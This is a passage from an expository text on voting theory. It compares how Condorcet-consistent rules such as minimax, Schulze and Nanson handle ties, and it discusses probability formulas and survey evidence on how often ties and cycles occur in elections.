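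An undefeated option x always passes this test. Every chain that leads to x ends with a comparison that x does not lose, so the chain's strength is at most zero. The direct comparison between x and y is itself a chain from x to y, with a strength of at least zero. The method therefore satisfies the inclusive principle.

The rule also satisfies the strict principle when the majority relation is acyclic. If w defeats y, the chain from w to y has positive strength. A chain of positive strength from y back to w would consist entirely of defeats, so it would form a cycle with w's defeat of y. Since there are no cycles, no such chain exists, and y is not a potential winner.

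The six-voter profile contains a cycle. Every chain between x and a rival includes a tie, so its strength is at most zero in either direction. Chains of equal strength link the three rivals to one another. All four options are therefore potential winners, and a tie-break can elect one that a majority would replace.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* makes this less arbitrary by proving that, when strength is measured by margins, the potential winners are the options that a single extra ballot could make the sole winner, however small its weight. In the six-voter profile, a ballot of y > z > w > x would make y the sole winner, because x would lose every comparison by a tiny amount and the cycle would break in y's favour. A supporter of the method can say that when a tie leaves the result this sensitive, every option that such a ballot could elect should remain possible. Someone who values stability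 can reply that nobody cast the extra ballot, and that no majority of the actual voters prefers another option to x.

In random simulations that Schulze cites, the Schulze method and minimax agreed in almost 99 per cent of cases. By Schulze's count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members use the Schulze method.

The strict Nanson rule also satisfies the inclusive principle. An undefeated option never has more votes against it than for it, so its score is never below the average and the rule never removes it. The ordinary Nanson rule violates the principle because it removes the 19-degree option in the thermostat example. In the six-voter profile, all four scores are zero, and both versions keep every option.

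| Rule | elects every undefeated option | elects only undefeated options | elects only undefeated options when there are three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimax on margins | yes | yes | yes |
| Schulze, with margins | yes | no | yes |
| strict Nanson | yes | no | yes |
| Nanson | no | no | yes |
| Copeland | no | no | yes |
| Black | no | no | no |

All six rules always elect a strong winner when there is one. Only minimax has "yes" in every column.

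### Three options and an even number of voters

*When ties are possible* (Diss, Dougherty and Heckelman 2023) examines the setting in the table's last column, with three candidates, an even number of voters and no indifference. The paper calls a rule weak Condorcet efficient if it always elects a weak winner when there is one, and proves that the Baldwin, Nanson, Copeland and ranked pairs rules all do so. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the option with the lowest Borda score. Ranked pairs accepts majority victories from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.

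Copeland's failure in the six-voter profile does not contradict this, because that profile has four options. With three options, a defeated option scores at most one point, from one victory and one defeat, while an undefeated option with a victory scores at least one and a half. If no undefeated option has a victory, then some option x ties both others. Those two must also tie, since otherwise the winner between them would be undefeated and have a victory. Every option is then undefeated.

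Without half-points for ties, Copeland's rule would give x and z one point each in the four-voter example, even though x defeats z.

Diss and colleagues also call the Borda count efficient "unless there are no ties". This does not hold for every profile with a tie, because in the eight-voter example x and y tie and the Borda count elects z. But the Borda count can fail only in this pattern. If the only tie is between two options that both defeat the third, those two have positive scores and the third a negative one. If there are two ties, the option with the only victory has the highest score, and if there are three, all the scores are equal.

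For the remaining rules, Diss and colleagues used simulations. In small groups, the Dowdall rule, which gives a full point for first place, half a point for second and a third for last, was typically the most likely to elect a weak winner. Anti-plurality, which elects the option with the fewest last places, was the least likely.

They also calculated how often a weak winner exists under the Impartial Anonymous Culture assumption, which treats every voting situation as equally likely. A voting situation is the number of voters who hold each possible ranking, regardless of which voters they are. Three options have six possible strict rankings, so two voters can produce 21 situations. In nine of them, the voters share a favourite, which is a strong winner. In the other twelve, they have different favourites, and both favourites are undefeated. The chance of a strong winner is therefore 9/21,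 or about 43 per cent.

For any even number of voters n, direct counting gives these probabilities:

strong winner: 15n(n + 2)(n + 4) / [16(n + 1)(n + 3)(n + 5)]

undefeated option but no strong winner: 15(n + 2)² / [4(n + 1)(n + 3)(n + 5)]

no undefeated option: n(n − 2)(n − 4) / [16(n + 1)(n + 3)(n + 5)]

The third formula extends the earlier argument about four voters and three options. Let n = 2m, and consider a cycle in which x defeats y, y defeats z and z defeats x. Each defeat needs at least m + 1 votes, so the cycle needs at least 3m + 3. Voters whose rankings belong to Condorcet's cycle contribute two votes each, and all other voters contribute one. If u voters have other rankings, the total is 4m − u. The number of votes beyond the minimum, plus u, is therefore m − 3.

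This sum has six terms: the spare votes in each of the three comparisons, and the number of voters with each of the three other rankings. Each way of dividing m − 3 among them gives exactly one voting situation with this cycle. There are C(m + 2, 5) ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The cycle in the opposite direction occurs in the same number of situations. Dividing the combined count for both cycles by the total number of voting situations, C(n + 5, 5), gives the formula.

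| Voters | strong winner | undefeated option but no strong winner | no undefeated option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| 6 | 64.9% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 25.2% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 82.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 91.0% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

The middle column of percentages is the one that matters for the weak criterion, because it covers the profiles where ties alone prevent a strong winner. The last column covers profiles where every option loses to another, so neither criterion applies. Ties are the more common reason for lacking a strong winner with up to 68 voters, and cycles are more common from 70 voters onwards.

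With an odd number of voters, ties cannot occur, so the middle column falls to zero. Adding a fifth member to a committee of four raises the chance of a strong winner from 57 to 95 per cent, and the remaining 5 per cent of cases are cycles.

### Ties and cycles in real electorates

The assumption behind these figures makes counting easier, but real preferences are less varied. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, looked for cycles in survey data from 253 elections in 59 countries, 212 of them parliamentary and 41 presidential. Respondents rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale after each election. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings, treated equal ratings as indifference, and compared each pair by relative majority rule, which counts only the respondents who prefer one of the two.

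A cycle left no winner in only one election, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011. Even that result is doubtful. About 74 per cent of 10,000 new samples drawn from the Peruvian responses had no cycle, and weighting the responses to correct for under-represented groups left no cycle. Across all the elections, only five of the 8,099 sets of three options formed a cycle.

Ties were also rare. Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material* (2025) lists joint winners in two elections, Slovenia's in 1996 and Hong Kong's in 2012. In Hong Kong, the Democratic Party shared first place with the Federation of Trade Unions. (In a January 2025 version of the paper, Barbaro and Kurella reported only two elections without a strict winner, but the later lists have three.) The weak criterion would apply in Slovenia and Hong Kong but not in Peru.

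These were ties among survey respondents, so they are weak evidence that the two electorates were evenly divided. A sample of about a thousand people can easily split evenly when the millions of voters it was drawn from do not.

The surveys averaged about 1,730 respondents. For three options and that many voters, the formulas predict a tie without a strong winner in about 0.2 per cent of elections and a cycle in about 6 per cent, or perhaps one tie and about 16 cycles in 253 elections. Unlike the model, the surveys often covered more than three parties and included many indifferent respondents, but they had clearly fewer cycles than predicted.

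Barbaro and Kurella think cycles are rare because voters' preferences largely follow ideology. Conditions that rule out cycles, such as value restriction, almost never hold exactly, since nearly every possible ranking has at least one supporter in a large survey. But cycles are still unlikely if few people rank the party in the middle last.

Their closest contest was the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results would create a cycle, but only respondents who rank GroenLinks > VVD > D66 help to reverse both, and only 50 did. A tie for first place would require just one comparison to change, but that comparison would have to come out exactly even.

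### When indifferent voters count

Desai and Kalandrakis (2022), in *The Core of the Party System*, reach a very different result from the same series of surveys. They tested which of 1,176 parties in 196 surveys could be undefeated or could be strong winners, allowing for sampling error. Every survey had at least one party that could be undefeated, but only 83 had one that could be a strong winner.

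Most of the contrast with Barbaro and Kurella probably comes from indifferent voters. Desai and Kalandrakis measure support as a share of the whole electorate. Indifferent voters therefore help a party to be undefeated, which requires enough voters to find it at least as good as each rival, but count against it as a strong winner, which requires enough voters to strictly prefer it. This measure is closer to absolute majority rule, and the undefeated parties resemble Demange's weak quasi-Condorcet winners.

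In the Dutch figures, D66 beat the VVD under relative majority rule, but only 36 per cent of respondents preferred it to the VVD. The rest preferred the VVD or had no preference between the two. If a defeat requires an absolute majority, neither party defeats the other, and D66 is no longer a strong winner.

Weak and strong winners differ in well over half of these surveys under one counting method, and almost never under another. The differences under the first method arise mainly because many people like two parties equally well, and exact ties account for little of them. A group that wants to know whether the weak criterion matters to it should therefore first decide how to count indifferent voters.

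Desai and Kalandrakis estimate that possibly undefeated parties in parliamentary systems are more than 20 percentage points more likely to join the government than other parties. They are also about 12 points more likely to lead it, or more than 40 points if they are also possible strong winners. Desai and Kalandrakis do not claim that either status causes the difference.

### Small groups

Ties should matter most in small groups, but there is less evidence about such groups. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* gives figures that Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, presented in 2024. There was a Condorcet winner in 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8 per cent of polls with at least 300 votes.

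The remaining 17 per cent of the smaller polls and 1.2 per cent of the larger ones include both ties and cycles, so the weak criterion could have supplied a winner in at most those shares of polls. If most of the failures were ties, they would be expected to become rarer as polls grow. But small groups can also produce cycles by chance, especially when they choose among many options, so the decline does not show that most were ties.

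In large public elections, the choice of voting rule matters far more than how ties are treated. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, 93.4 per cent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. In parliamentary elections under proportional representation, the largest party was the Condorcet winner only 61 per cent of the time. Both kinds of mismatch were much more common than joint winners, of which there were two in 253 elections. By contrast, when a board of four chooses among three options and no member is indifferent between any of them, only a tie can prevent a strong winner.
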